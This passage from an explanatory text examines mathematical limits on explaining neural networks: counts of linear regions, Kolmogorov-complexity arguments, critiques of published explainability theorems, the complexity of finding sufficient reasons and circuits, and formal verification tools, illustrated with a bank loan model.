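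*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that experiments on both images and language support the theory, but says it is unclear how far the formal results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can also combine what they memorise to handle new cases. If so, a list of exceptions would not be enough to explain a model, because the model might combine the memorised kiwi with a memorised type of cage to classify a picture unlike anything in its training data.

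### Counting the pieces of a network

Another way to measure the loan network's complexity is to look at the linear pieces that make up its output. Its hundred inner units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative totals with zero. For any applicant, some units are on and the others output zero. As long as the same units stay on, the score is a weighted sum of the ten input variables plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into regions, and the network's output on each region is one linear piece. An analyst could, in principle, explain the model completely by listing the regions, with the ten weights and the constant for each.

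A network with a hundred units that can each be on or off has at most 2^100, or about 10^30, regions. Not all of these combinations can occur, but deep networks can still have an enormous number of regions. Montufar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the maximum number grows exponentially with the number of layers. A layer can fold its input space so that two different regions produce the same values. Whatever the next layer does then happens in both regions, just as one cut through a folded sheet of paper makes two holes.

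Even a network with one input can have a graph with many pieces, because each layer can fold the range in half and double the number of pieces. Matus Telgarsky constructed a network with 3n + 4 units whose graph is a sawtooth with 2^n teeth, so with n = 20, 64 units produce over a million teeth.

Networks in practice have far fewer pieces than this. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, studied networks with random parameters, which is how training starts. They proved that the average number of pieces along a line segment through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of units. They then trained networks on MNIST until they classified 95 to 98 per cent of test images correctly. Before training, a line crossed about as many pieces as the network had units. The number fell slightly early in training and then rose again, but it stayed within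 a small factor of its starting value. They also found that adding a little random noise to the sawtooth network's parameters destroyed most of the teeth.

By this estimate, an analyst who varied only Anna's income might find up to about a hundred pieces, which is a manageable number. The whole input space is a different matter. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, gives Hanin and Rolnick's bound on the average number of regions for a network with N units and d input variables. When N is larger than d, it is on the order of

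(TN)^d / d!,

where T is a constant that depends on the network's parameters. With T = 1, the loan network could have about 28 trillion regions. When there are fewer units than inputs, the bound is on the order of 2^N, which is about 6 × 10^57 for a digit network with 192 units. Hanin and Rolnick called their other paper on the subject *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. Few here means few compared with the theoretical maximum, because the bound in that paper still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Their experiments found the bound to be tight both before and during training, even when the networks had to memorise their data.

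Newer measurements on small networks also found far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimated about 4,400 regions for networks with two layers of 128 units, compared with an upper bound of 66 million, and about 7,100 for networks with four layers, compared with a bound of 4.4 × 10^15. The regions may be simpler still around realistic inputs, though this helps only with average-case explanations. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites earlier work that found the regions near a trained network's data to be relatively simple.

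Researchers still measure complexity by counting pieces, as in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026), which applies the count to networks that learn without human labels. But the count is a poor measure of how long an explanation has to be. The sawtooth has a million teeth, but the instruction "fold the range in half twenty times" is enough to draw it. The loan network's trillions of regions all follow from the same 3,151 parameters, and crossing from one region into the next usually switches a single unit on or off. If the units switch in a regular pattern, there may be a much shorter description than a list of regions.

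## Is there a short explanation that is right for every input?

A description can be far shorter than a list of a function's pieces if it captures the pattern behind them, as the folding instruction does for the sawtooth. The usual measure of how short a description of a function f can get is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. Parity on a hundred bits has about 10^30 inputs, but one line of code can compute it correctly for all of them by counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd.

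The exact number depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program written for one language will run in another if it comes with a translator, so changing languages adds at most the length of the translator. This hardly matters for a function that needs a billion bits, but the translator could easily be longer than the loan model's three-sentence rule.

Nobody can calculate K(f) in general. The length of any program that computes f is an upper limit on K(f), but proving that no shorter program exists would require knowing what all the shorter programs do, and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever stop running. We can therefore define precisely what a short complete explanation of a network would be, but we may have no way to find out whether one exists.

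Most functions have no short explanation that is right for every input, as a count of programs shows. There are 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of at most k bits, and each computes at most one function. There are 2^1024 functions that take ten yes/no variables and give a yes/no output, so fewer than one in eight million has a program of 1,000 bits or less. For nearly all of them, the shortest program is about as long as the full table of 1,024 outputs. But training doesn't pick a function at random, so this count doesn't establish how complex any trained model is.

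### Simpler explanations must err somewhere

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a second function g that predicts the model's output. It measures the complexity of g by K(g), the length of the shortest program that computes g. Its complexity gap theorem states that if g is simpler than the model f, the two disagree on at least one input.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that K(g) is smaller than K(f) and that g and f agree on every input. Then they are the same function, so the shortest program for g also computes f. But that program is shorter than K(f), which is by definition the length of the shortest program for f. This is a contradiction, so g and f must disagree somewhere. (Rao's version requires a gap of at least some constant, which allows for differences between languages.)

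The theorem compares the explanation with the shortest program for the model, which may be much shorter than the model as the bank stores it. The three-sentence rule is far shorter than the loan network's 3,151 parameters but still gives the right decision for every applicant. Summarizing the theorem as "no explanation simpler than the model can be perfect" can therefore mislead readers into thinking that no large network has a short explanation that is right for every input.

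The theorem also doesn't determine how often a simpler explanation errs, or how badly. Suppose the bank makes one exception, reversing the model's decision for one of the 10^20 combinations of values. Specifying a typical combination takes about 66 bits, so the shortest program for the model is now about 66 bits longer. The three-sentence rule is simpler than the new model, so it must be wrong somewhere, but it is wrong in only one case out of 10^20.

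Rao also derives a minimum for the worst-case error, which is the smallest difference between any of the model's outputs and another possible output. For a yes/no decision, the minimum is the difference between yes and no, which is the error of any wrong answer. For a score with eight decimal places, it is one unit in the last place. The minimum is the same whether the explanation is 66 bits or 66 billion bits simpler than the model.

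This weakens Rao's conclusion that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible explanation error. Rao assumes that people can understand explanations only up to some fixed length, and that a sufficiently capable model is more complex than that. Rao then claims that the error stops being negligible as the gap in complexity grows. But the minimum error doesn't depend on the gap, and an explanation that fails in one case out of 10^20 has negligible average error.

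The argument does support the narrower conclusion that a regulator cannot demand, for every possible model, an explanation that is below a fixed length and never wrong. Rao suspects that the European Union's AI Act may come close to such a demand, because Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But people can interpret an output without an account of the model that is correct for every input, so Article 13 needn't be contradictory. Rao's advice that a rule should specify how much error it tolerates and for what purpose is sensible whether or not the theorem holds.

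### When every short explanation is often wrong

For some functions, short explanations are wrong on many inputs. Suppose a coin toss determines the output for each of the 2^n combinations of n yes/no variables. Rao claims that, almost certainly, every explanation of up to roughly 2^n − n bits disagrees with the resulting function on at least a quarter of the inputs.

A simple counterexample shows that Rao's limit is too high. An explanation can list the outputs for half of the inputs and, for the rest, give whichever output is more common among them. It is right about the first half and at least half of the rest, so it is wrong on at most a quarter of the inputs, and usually slightly less. It takes about half of 2^n bits. With ten variables that is a little over 500 bits, while Rao's limit is about 1,014.

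A cleverer explanation needs only about 0.19 × 2^n bits. To see where this number comes from, write N for the number of inputs, 2^n. A single explanation is within a quarter of the inputs of about 2^(0.81N) functions, where

0.81 ≈ −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾.

There are 2^N functions, so covering most of them takes at least about 2^(0.19N) different explanations, and specifying one of these takes about 0.19N bits. Rate-distortion theory, Claude Shannon's theory of how far a signal can be compressed when some errors are acceptable, shows that about this many bits are also enough.

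Rao's proof supports a limit close to this one. It multiplies the number of explanations, about 2^k, by the chance that a given explanation matches at least three quarters of the outputs, which is at most about 2^(−0.18N). The product is small only if k is below about 0.18N, but Rao allows k to be almost as large as N, where the product is enormous.

The result is still strong with the smaller number. For twenty yes/no variables, an explanation that is right three quarters of the time takes about 198,000 bits, and for a hundred variables it takes about 2.4 × 10^29. Unlike the complexity gap theorem, this is an average-case result, so confining an explanation's errors to inputs that never occur doesn't avoid the bound. But no model could learn such a function from examples. The functions that models do learn have structure, which usually makes a shorter description possible.

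### How long is an explanation of a smooth function?

Many models give similar scores to similar inputs. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. Suppose every input variable runs from 0 to 1 and an explanation may be off by at most δ for any input.

Rao explains such a function by dividing the input space into m^d equal cubes, where d is the number of variables, and giving the function's value at the centre of each. No point in a cube is farther than √d/(2m) from the centre, so the error is at most L√d/(2m). Choosing m = L√d/(2δ), rounded up, brings this down to δ. Each value takes on the order of log(L/δ) bits, and for a fixed number of variables the total is of order

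(L/δ)^d × log(L/δ).

With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, ten variables need 16^10 cubes, which is just over a trillion. This is Bellman's grid again.

Rao infers that the length of explanations of smooth functions grows exponentially with the number of variables. But the grid shows only that exponentially many bits are enough. The same function might have a far shorter explanation, as Bellman and Dreyfus hoped when they replaced their grid with a polynomial. Proving exponential growth requires showing that some functions need exponentially many bits.

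Rao offers such a lower bound, claiming that for any Lipschitz function, an explanation of k bits has a worst-case error of at least the order of L × 2^(−k/d). As stated, this can't be right. A model that gives everyone a score of 0.5 is Lipschitz for every L, and the short explanation "the score is always 0.5" has no error. The proof goes wrong by assuming that every function varies within a region as much as L allows.

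Even if we apply the bound only to the most complicated functions, it doesn't imply exponential growth. Setting the error to δ and solving for k gives about d × log₂(L/δ) bits, which only doubles when the number of variables, d, doubles. For ten variables and L/δ = 10, that is 33 bits, about as much information as a ten-digit phone number.

A sound lower bound comes from older work. Suppose there is one variable, L = 1, and the range is divided into four equal parts. Each part contains a tent, pointing up or down, with sides of slope 1 and a height of 0.125. At the centre of a part, an upward and a downward tent differ by 0.25. No explanation can be within 0.1 of both, so each of the 16 possible arrangements needs a different explanation.

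With ten variables, the same construction has 4^10, or 1,048,576, cubes with a tent in each. That makes 2^1,048,576 functions, and each needs a different explanation. There are fewer than 2^1,048,576 programs shorter than 1,048,576 bits, so at least one of the functions has no explanation shorter than that.

| Variables | Rao's lower bound, in bits | Bits needed for some arrangement of tents | Cubes in the grid |
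|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 16 | 64 |
| 10 | 33 | 1,048,576 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 100 | 332 | 1.6 × 10^60 | about 10^170 |

All rows assume L = 1 and δ = 0.1, and the second column ignores the constant in Rao's bound. The true requirement for the most complicated function lies between the value in the third column and the number of bits needed to fill in the grid.

Mathematicians express such results in terms of ε-entropy, a concept that *Covering numbers for bounded variation functions* (2018) credits to Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov. The ε-entropy of a class of functions is the base-2 logarithm of the size of the smallest collection that has a member within ε of every function in the class. This is the number of bits needed to specify one member of the collection. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) uses the same kind of construction to prove that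 the ε-entropy of Lipschitz functions with L = 1 is at least ε^(−d). *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions* (2026) also counts disjoint bumps and gets an order of (L/δ)^d, in agreement with Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov. Its upper and lower bounds differ by a factor that itself grows exponentially with d, so they establish the growth but leave the constants uncertain.

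The exponential growth applies to the most complicated functions in the class and to explanations that must be accurate everywhere. A much shorter explanation can be enough if only the average error matters. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) approximates Lipschitz functions of many variables by polynomials of low degree, and measures the average error over inputs drawn from distributions such as a bell curve. For a fixed degree, the number of coefficients grows only as a power of the number of variables.

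In a further average-case result from Rao, the exponent is the intrinsic dimension of the data instead of the number of variables. This greatly reduces the number of values, but even the lowest estimate of intrinsic dimension for ImageNet's photographs leaves far too many to list.

Rao also claims that local explanations are short, with a length that grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ for inputs within a distance r of the one to explain. This holds if r is at most δ/L, because the output then changes by at most δ. The bank could tell Anna that everyone within 0.1 of her has a score within 0.1 of hers. That is short and correct, but it doesn't tell her which variable to change. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao's proof divides the neighbourhood into small regions and uses a program that returns the right value for each, but it doesn't count the bits needed to store those values. The tents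 also fit inside a neighbourhood, so once it is much wider than δ/L, the length needed is again exponential in the number of variables.

### Accurate models of complicated environments

All these results concern a function on its own. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to how well the model performs and how complicated its task is. Their model may give different outputs for the same input, as a chatbot does, so they write Q(y|x) for the probability that it produces output y for input x. A completely faithful explanation for x is a text from which a fixed program, the interpreter, can calculate all these probabilities to any desired precision.

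They measure the difficulty of the task by C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output y when it is given x. If an explanation for x has a length of ℓ bits, then

−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output. The first term measures performance, and it is close to zero if the model is nearly certain to give the correct output. The same inequality holds for averages over any distribution of inputs and correct outputs.

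We can derive it by imagining that we send the correct output to someone who already has the input. The message has two parts. The first is the explanation, which takes ℓ bits and lets the receiver calculate the probability of every output. The second identifies the correct output. To write the second part, we place all the possible outputs end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and give enough binary digits to specify an interval inside the correct output's segment. An output with a probability of 1/8 takes about three digits, and in general an output takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) digits, plus a few more.

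The receiver also needs to know where the explanation ends, which takes about 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) bits, and needs a decoding program of fixed length. Together, these pieces form a program that produces y from x. This program can't be shorter than the shortest one that does so, which gives the inequality.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things cannot all coexist: a complex environment, a model that performs well, an explanation short enough to understand, and complete faithfulness. They expect people to insist on the first three in most applications, so they recommend giving up complete faithfulness. They add that AI governance should assume explanations will always be incomplete.

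The inequality is correct, but it requires very little. A program can produce any output by containing it, so C(y|x) is never more than the length of the output plus a constant. A 1,000-token chatbot answer, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, takes fewer than 16,000 bits, or about two kilobytes, so the inequality never forces an explanation of that answer to be much longer. A yes/no classifier such as the loan model outputs a single bit, so the inequality requires almost nothing of its explanations.

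The inequality sets a minimum length for the explanation of one input. A global explanation covers every input, so the inequality applies to it too, but the minimum stays the same. For example, a complete explanation of a model that has memorised a phone book with a million random ten-digit numbers has to contain all of them, which takes about 33 million bits. Each answer has only 33 bits, so the inequality can't give a minimum much above that.

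The two-part message gives a better result if it contains many answers at once. Treat a list of a million names as one input and the list of their numbers as one output. If the model is always right, the first term is zero, and the explanation needs about 33 million bits. More generally, a complete explanation of an accurate model must be about as long as all the facts that the model gets right and that nobody can derive from the questions. In Feldman's calculation, the model memorised 8,500 labels that no general rule predicts. With a thousand possible categories, those labels take about 85,000 bits, which is a lot for a person to read but doesn't grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

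Another difficulty is that the constant c in the proof includes minus three times the length of the interpreter. If explanations are in a small formal language, the interpreter can be short. If they are in ordinary English, the interpreter has to turn any English explanation into exact probabilities, and the only programs that come close to this are large language models with billions of bits of parameters. The constant would then far outweigh the two kilobytes, and the inequality would hold for an explanation of any length.

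Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, so it doesn't apply to one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. They also acknowledge that C(y|x) is practically impossible to calculate for real tasks, so it is a hypothesis that a language model's environment is complex in their sense. The inequality is therefore weak evidence for their advice not to wait for a completely faithful explanation, though the advice may well be right.

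### A complete description that nobody can read

A trained network's Kolmogorov complexity cannot be much greater than the size of its parameters, however many input variables it has, because a short program that carries out the network's arithmetic, followed by the parameters, computes its output for every input. The loan network's 3,151 parameters take about 50,000 bits at 16 bits each. Some smooth functions of ten variables take over a million bits to describe even to within 0.1, so the loan network can't compute any of them.

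An actual model can have a far shorter description than the exponential length that an arbitrary function could require. An arbitrary smooth function of 784 pixels could require 4^784, or about 10^472, bits, but a network with a million parameters that takes 28 by 28 images as input can be completely described in 16 million bits, or two megabytes. Each added pixel lengthens that description only by its weights in the first layer, which is 50 parameters if the layer has 50 units.

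Two megabytes of text is already longer than most novels, and current language models are far larger. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes. Suzuki and Wang base their estimate of human reading speed on 238 words a minute for English non-fiction, which comes to about 4 billion bits a year for someone who never stops. At that rate, reading the parameters once would take 280 years, or 840 years at eight hours a day. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would reduce the 280 years to 70, but the rounding slightly changes the model's outputs, so the smaller file is a complete description of a slightly different model.

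Parameters can fail to explain even a small model like the loan network, so their number may not be the only reason they don't explain a large one. At the same speed, someone could read all the loan network's parameters in under seven minutes. Suzuki and Wang cite a world record of 70,000 memorised digits of pi, at most 233,000 bits, so the record holder could presumably memorise the whole network. With enough patience, this person could calculate the decision for any applicant, but they still might not notice that seven of the ten input variables make no difference. To understand the model, they would also have to see what its decisions have in common, which a list of parameters doesn't show directly.

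A much shorter description of a network wouldn't necessarily help us understand it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random parameters. If the computer's arithmetic is exactly reproducible, anyone with the training program and the starting value of its random number generator could rerun the training and get the same network. The program and the starting value would therefore be a complete description of the network, far shorter than its parameters. Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of a description, not the enormous computation this one would take to run or whether reading the program would show why the network ranks one move above another.

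The chess network is a counterexample to Rao's claim that the Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the least mental effort needed to understand it. Suzuki and Wang claim only that an explanation must be short for people to understand it, and that shortness alone is not enough. The phone book is an exception even to this more careful claim. It takes 33 million bits and cannot be compressed much, but anyone who knows the alphabet can find the number for any name and can see that changing one entry would leave the others unchanged.

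## How hard is it to compute an explanation with a guarantee?

A short explanation is of little use if nobody can find or check it. Suppose the bank wants to tell Ben that his income, debt and three months in the job guarantee his refusal, whatever else is on his application. This is true under the three-sentence rule, but to be sure of it, the bank has to rule out exceptions among the 10^14 combinations of values for the other seven variables. Computer scientists have studied whether any method can give such guarantees much faster than trying every combination.

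### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of input variables that, if their values are kept fixed, guarantee the same decision whatever values the other variables take. A contrastive reason is a set of variables that can change the decision if their values change. The bank gave Anna a contrastive reason, her debt, and also told her the value that would have got her the loan.

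With a smaller rule, we can find all the reasons by hand. It has three yes/no variables: whether the applicant has a small debt, a high income, and a settled job. The bank approves everyone who has a small debt, or both a high income and a settled job. Carla has a large debt, a high income and a new job, so the bank refuses her. If we fix the values of some of her variables, we call each way of filling in the rest a completion.

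| Variables fixed at Carla's values | Completions | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 |
| Debt | 4 | 3 |
| Income | 4 | 1 |
| Job | 4 | 2 |
| Debt and income | 2 | 1 |
| Debt and job | 2 | 2 |
| Income and job | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Debt and job together are Carla's smallest sufficient reason, because with those two fixed, the bank refuses her whatever her income. Debt alone isn't enough, since someone with a large debt can still get a loan with a high income and a settled job. Her debt and her job are each a contrastive reason on their own. Her income is not, because the bank would still refuse her if it were lower. In general, a set of variables is sufficient exactly when changing the others cannot overturn the decision.

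A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if no smaller set of variables within it is also sufficient, but a subset-minimal reason is not always the smallest one. David has a small debt, a high income and a settled job. His debt alone guarantees his approval. His income and job together also guarantee it, though neither does so alone. Both reasons are therefore subset-minimal, but only the first is the smallest.

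The exponential growth has two sources. If a model has n yes/no variables and a proposed reason fixes k of them, there are 2^(n−k) combinations of values for the remaining variables to check. Fixing 5 of 100 variables leaves about 4 × 10^28 combinations. There are also 2^n sets of variables that someone could propose as a reason.

### Trees, weighted sums and networks

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows with their size. An algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. A yes/no problem is in NP if every yes answer has a proof that a fast algorithm can check, and in coNP if every no answer has such a proof. It is in Σ2P if every yes answer has a proof that a fast algorithm could check given instant answers to NP problems.

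Deciding whether a refused applicant could be approved by changing at most three variables is in NP, because one run of the model can check a proposed change. Deciding whether the applicant's values for a given set of variables guarantee refusal, whatever the other values are, is in coNP, because a single approved application that shares those values disproves it. Deciding whether some set of three variables guarantees refusal in this way is in Σ2P, because checking a proposed set is itself a coNP problem.

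A problem is hard for a class of problems if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it. All the hardness results below depend on that belief or a similar one.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues worked out the complexity classes of several questions about explanations for models with yes/no inputs and outputs. #P, in the last row, is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP.

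| Question | Decision tree | Weighted sum with a cut-off | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k variables overturn the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k variables? | NP-complete | fast | Σ2P-complete |
| How many completions get approved? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

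A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, and each branch ends in a decision. To check a sufficient reason, an algorithm only has to follow the branches that the fixed values leave open and see whether they all end in the same decision. Finding the smallest reason is hard even for a tree because there are so many sets of variables to choose from. For a weighted sum, an algorithm can find it without searching through those sets. It ranks the variables by how much each could push the sum towards the opposite decision, then fixes them in order, starting with the largest, until the rest can no longer change the decision.

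Neural networks are harder because they can simulate any logic circuit. A ReLU unit computes NOT as max(0, 1 − x), and AND as max(0, x + y − 1). A network can therefore take a school timetable as input and output 1 if it meets a long list of conditions. If a timetable fails, the network outputs 0, and the empty set is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when no timetable meets the conditions. So a fast way to check sufficient reasons for every network would also be a fast way to tell whether a given list of conditions can be met.

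Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding a smallest sufficient reason remains NP-hard even when the network has only one inner layer.

The counting result also makes exact Shapley values hard to compute. For a yes/no decision, one input's Shapley values add up to the model's output minus its average output. With ten independent fifty-fifty variables, that average times 1,024 is the number of approved inputs. Anyone who could quickly compute exact Shapley values could therefore count the approved inputs, which is #P-complete even for a weighted sum with a cut-off. (The sum's score, before the cut-off, is easy. Each variable gets its weight times the difference between its value and its average.)

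Approximate counting is much easier. A sample of ten thousand random completions is enough to estimate the approved share to within about one percentage point, however many variables there are. But the sample can't distinguish a share of zero from a share of one in 2^95, and checking a sufficient reason in the strict sense requires that distinction.

### Circuits inside the network

Some researchers explain a network's behaviour in terms of its units instead of its input variables. They look for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces some behaviour when the other units are switched off. Adolfi and colleagues studied how hard it is to find one.

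Finding a circuit of limited size that gives the right output for one input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to be right for every input, the problem becomes Σ2P-complete. The local version is easier because one run is enough to check a proposed circuit, whereas the global version requires checking it over the whole input space. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that fast algorithms can't reliably get close to the smallest circuit, under several definitions of close.

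They found an easier problem that may still be useful. Suppose an analyst switches off the loan network's hundred units one at a time, leaving each one off. The full network gives the right decision for Ben, and we can assume that the network with every unit off does not, so the decision must change at some step. The units still on just before that step form a circuit that gives the right decision but fails without the unit switched off next. Finding this circuit takes at most about a hundred runs, but its other units may be unnecessary.

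Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods for finding circuits in effect solve this easier problem, which would explain why the circuits they find are often larger than necessary or fail on new inputs. That is plausible, but a method can also fail because it is badly designed, so these failures are weak evidence that finding circuits in trained networks is as hard as in the worst case.

### Why explaining the whole model can be easier

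Global sufficient reasons often take less work to compute than local ones, whereas for circuits global explanations take more. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines a global sufficient reason as a set of variables that is a sufficient reason for every input. For the bank's original rule, income, debt and months in the job form such a set. The paper proves that a model has only one such set from which no variable can be removed, and that this set contains every variable that ever affects the model's output. An algorithm can therefore test the variables one at a time instead of searching through combinations of them. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier globally than locally for decision trees and neural networks, but harder for weighted sums.

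This definition is too strict for most purposes. A variable that matters for one applicant in 10^20 must be on the list, so the list for a trained network may well contain every variable. The usual remedy is to accept a set of variables that determines the decision with some probability, such as 95 per cent. For one applicant, 95 per cent of the people who share the applicant's values on those variables then get the same decision. The global version averages this percentage over all applicants.

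In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) compared the two versions when the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. A fast algorithm can find a subset-minimal global reason for any model that runs in polynomial time. The local version is NP-hard for neural networks and for combinations of many decision trees.

The cause is monotonicity, the property that adding a variable to a set can never lower its score. Carla's score isn't monotone, since fixing her debt gives 3/4 but fixing her income as well lowers it to 1/2. It falls because people with high incomes are more likely to get loans.

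The global score can't fall in this way. Suppose that 60 per cent of a group of applicants get a loan. Two random members of the group get the same decision with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If another variable splits the group into equal halves with approval rates of 80 and 40 per cent, the probabilities become 0.68 and 0.52, so the average rises to 0.60. The score of an approved applicant in the second half drops from 60 to 40 per cent, but other applicants' gains always make up for such losses.

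With a monotone score, an algorithm can start with all the variables and repeatedly remove the one whose removal lowers the score least. It stops when any further removal would take the score below the threshold. Removing more variables never raises the score, so no smaller subset of the result can meet the threshold. For a hundred variables, this takes at most 5,050 checks.

The same procedure can stop before it reaches the smallest reason, because it removes only one variable at a time. Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants who have either a foreign address or a foreign phone number but not both. One applicant in ten has a foreign address and, independently, one in ten has a foreign phone number. Emil has both, so the model approves him. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the procedure can't remove either variable, because the model approves only 10 per cent of applicants with a foreign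 address and 10 per cent of those with a foreign phone number. Yet the empty set would pass, because the model approves 82 per cent of all applicants.

Finding the smallest global reason is still hard, but two further properties make it easier to approximate if the variables are independent. The score for contrastive reasons is submodular, meaning a variable adds less the more variables are already in the set. Adding the most helpful variable at each step therefore gives a set whose size is within a factor of the smallest that grows only logarithmically with the size of the dataset. The score for sufficient reasons is supermodular, meaning variables add more as the set grows, and the guarantee is weaker. For local reasons, Bassan and colleagues proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor.

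### What a list of variables leaves out

A global reason of this kind lists variables that usually determine the decision, but not how they determine it. Koriche and Bounia trained a small neural network on a public credit dataset with 20 variables. For this network, the best three yes/no variables are whether the applicant has no current account, whether the loan runs for more than 18 months, and whether savings are below 100. The list doesn't show which applicants the network approves.

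Two random applicants who agree on all three listed variables still get different decisions 24.7 per cent of the time. To let people predict decisions from the list, an analyst could add a table showing the more common decision for each of the eight combinations of values. By a short calculation, that table would be wrong for between 14 and 25 per cent of applicants.

Computing from a fixed dataset is fast, but the dataset covers very little of the input space. If the bank has 10,000 past applicants, spread evenly over variables with a hundred values each, any three variables have a million combinations of values, and about 99 per cent of applicants share theirs with nobody else. An applicant who is alone in a group always agrees with the group, so almost any three variables would score above 99 per cent, including three that make no difference to the model. Sorting the values into a few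 levels reduces this problem but may hide a threshold.

Koriche and Bounia argue that a reason fitted to such a sparse dataset can miss interactions. Their experiments don't test this directly, because they draw as many fresh random inputs as needed. The experiments compare their method with one that adds the most helpful variable at each step. When the model was a parity of two or more hidden variables, the step-by-step method found the best set in only 7 of 120 runs, because no variable helps until all the others are in the set. Their method, which looks for large Fourier weights as SPEX does, succeeded every time. Removing variables one at a time would also find a parity, since removing any of its variables lowers the score to one half.

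The difference nearly disappeared on nine real datasets with 8 to 20 variables. The step-by-step method was never more than 0.018 from the best possible score, and the new method was never more than 0.004 from it. On the five datasets described in detail, the step-by-step method chose five variables in a fraction of a second, while the new method took between 4 and 41 minutes. For yes/no variables, each additional variable in the reason roughly quadruples the number of model runs. The new method also assumes that the variables are independent, so it counts the model's decisions on combinations that never occur.

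### What verification tools can handle

Hardness results concern the worst network of a given size, such as one built to encode a timetabling problem, and people don't train networks to do that. Formal verification is a good test of how much this difference matters, because checking a sufficient reason is a verification problem.

To check Ben's reason, a verification tool fixes his income, debt and months in the job and lets the other seven variables range freely. It then works out the lowest and highest totals that each unit in the first layer can receive. A unit whose total lies between 2 and 5 is always on, and one whose total lies between −3 and −1 is always off. If the range is −1 to 4, the unit is undecided. The tool uses these ranges to calculate the ranges for the second layer and then for the score. If the highest possible score is below the cut-off, the tool has proved the refusal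 for all 10^14 completions at once.

Often the range of scores includes the cut-off although no actual completion reaches it, because the calculation assumes that all units can reach their extremes at once, which may be impossible. The tool then picks an undecided unit and considers two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off, each with narrower ranges. Once every unit is decided, the network is a weighted sum and the answer is exact. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, but now with the number of undecided units, so a hundred of them could lead to 2^100 cases. Sometimes a few splits are enough.

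Research teams compare their tools in a yearly competition. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines this kind of splitting with tighter bounds that it computes on graphics processors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists these among the competition's networks.

| Network | Parameters | Input variables |
|---|---|---|
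| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers for small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Other classifiers for small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16, a classifier for larger photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The table lists networks that the organisers set as problems, and tools may time out on many of the questions about them. Size is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is far larger than the transformers, but some questions about it let only a single pixel vary. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformers, had cut them down to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify. These small transformers classify only about 60 per cent of images correctly. The questions about them let each pixel change by 1/255 of its range, whereas a sufficient reason lets its free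 pixels vary over the whole range, which makes the bounds much looser. Language models are usually transformers too, and one with 70 billion parameters is about a million times as large as the transformers in the table.

The competition's scoring reflects the difference between NP and coNP. The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports an exception has to produce it, and a single run of the network shows whether it is real. There is no such simple check for a report that no exception exists. Tools lose 150 points for a wrong answer and gain 10 for a right one.

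The loan network is small by these standards, with 3,151 parameters and ten input variables, so a tool could probably check Ben's reason. It might even be able to check the assurance that the other seven variables never affect anyone's decision. The analyst would give the tool two copies of the network, whose inputs must match on income, debt and months in the job but can differ on everything else, and ask whether one copy can approve while the other refuses. If the model follows the three-sentence rule exactly, this can't happen. A network that had only learned something close to the rule would probably fail the test, because even a tiny weight on another variable can change the decision for an applicant right at the cut-off.

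## Can reading the parameters avoid the exponential?

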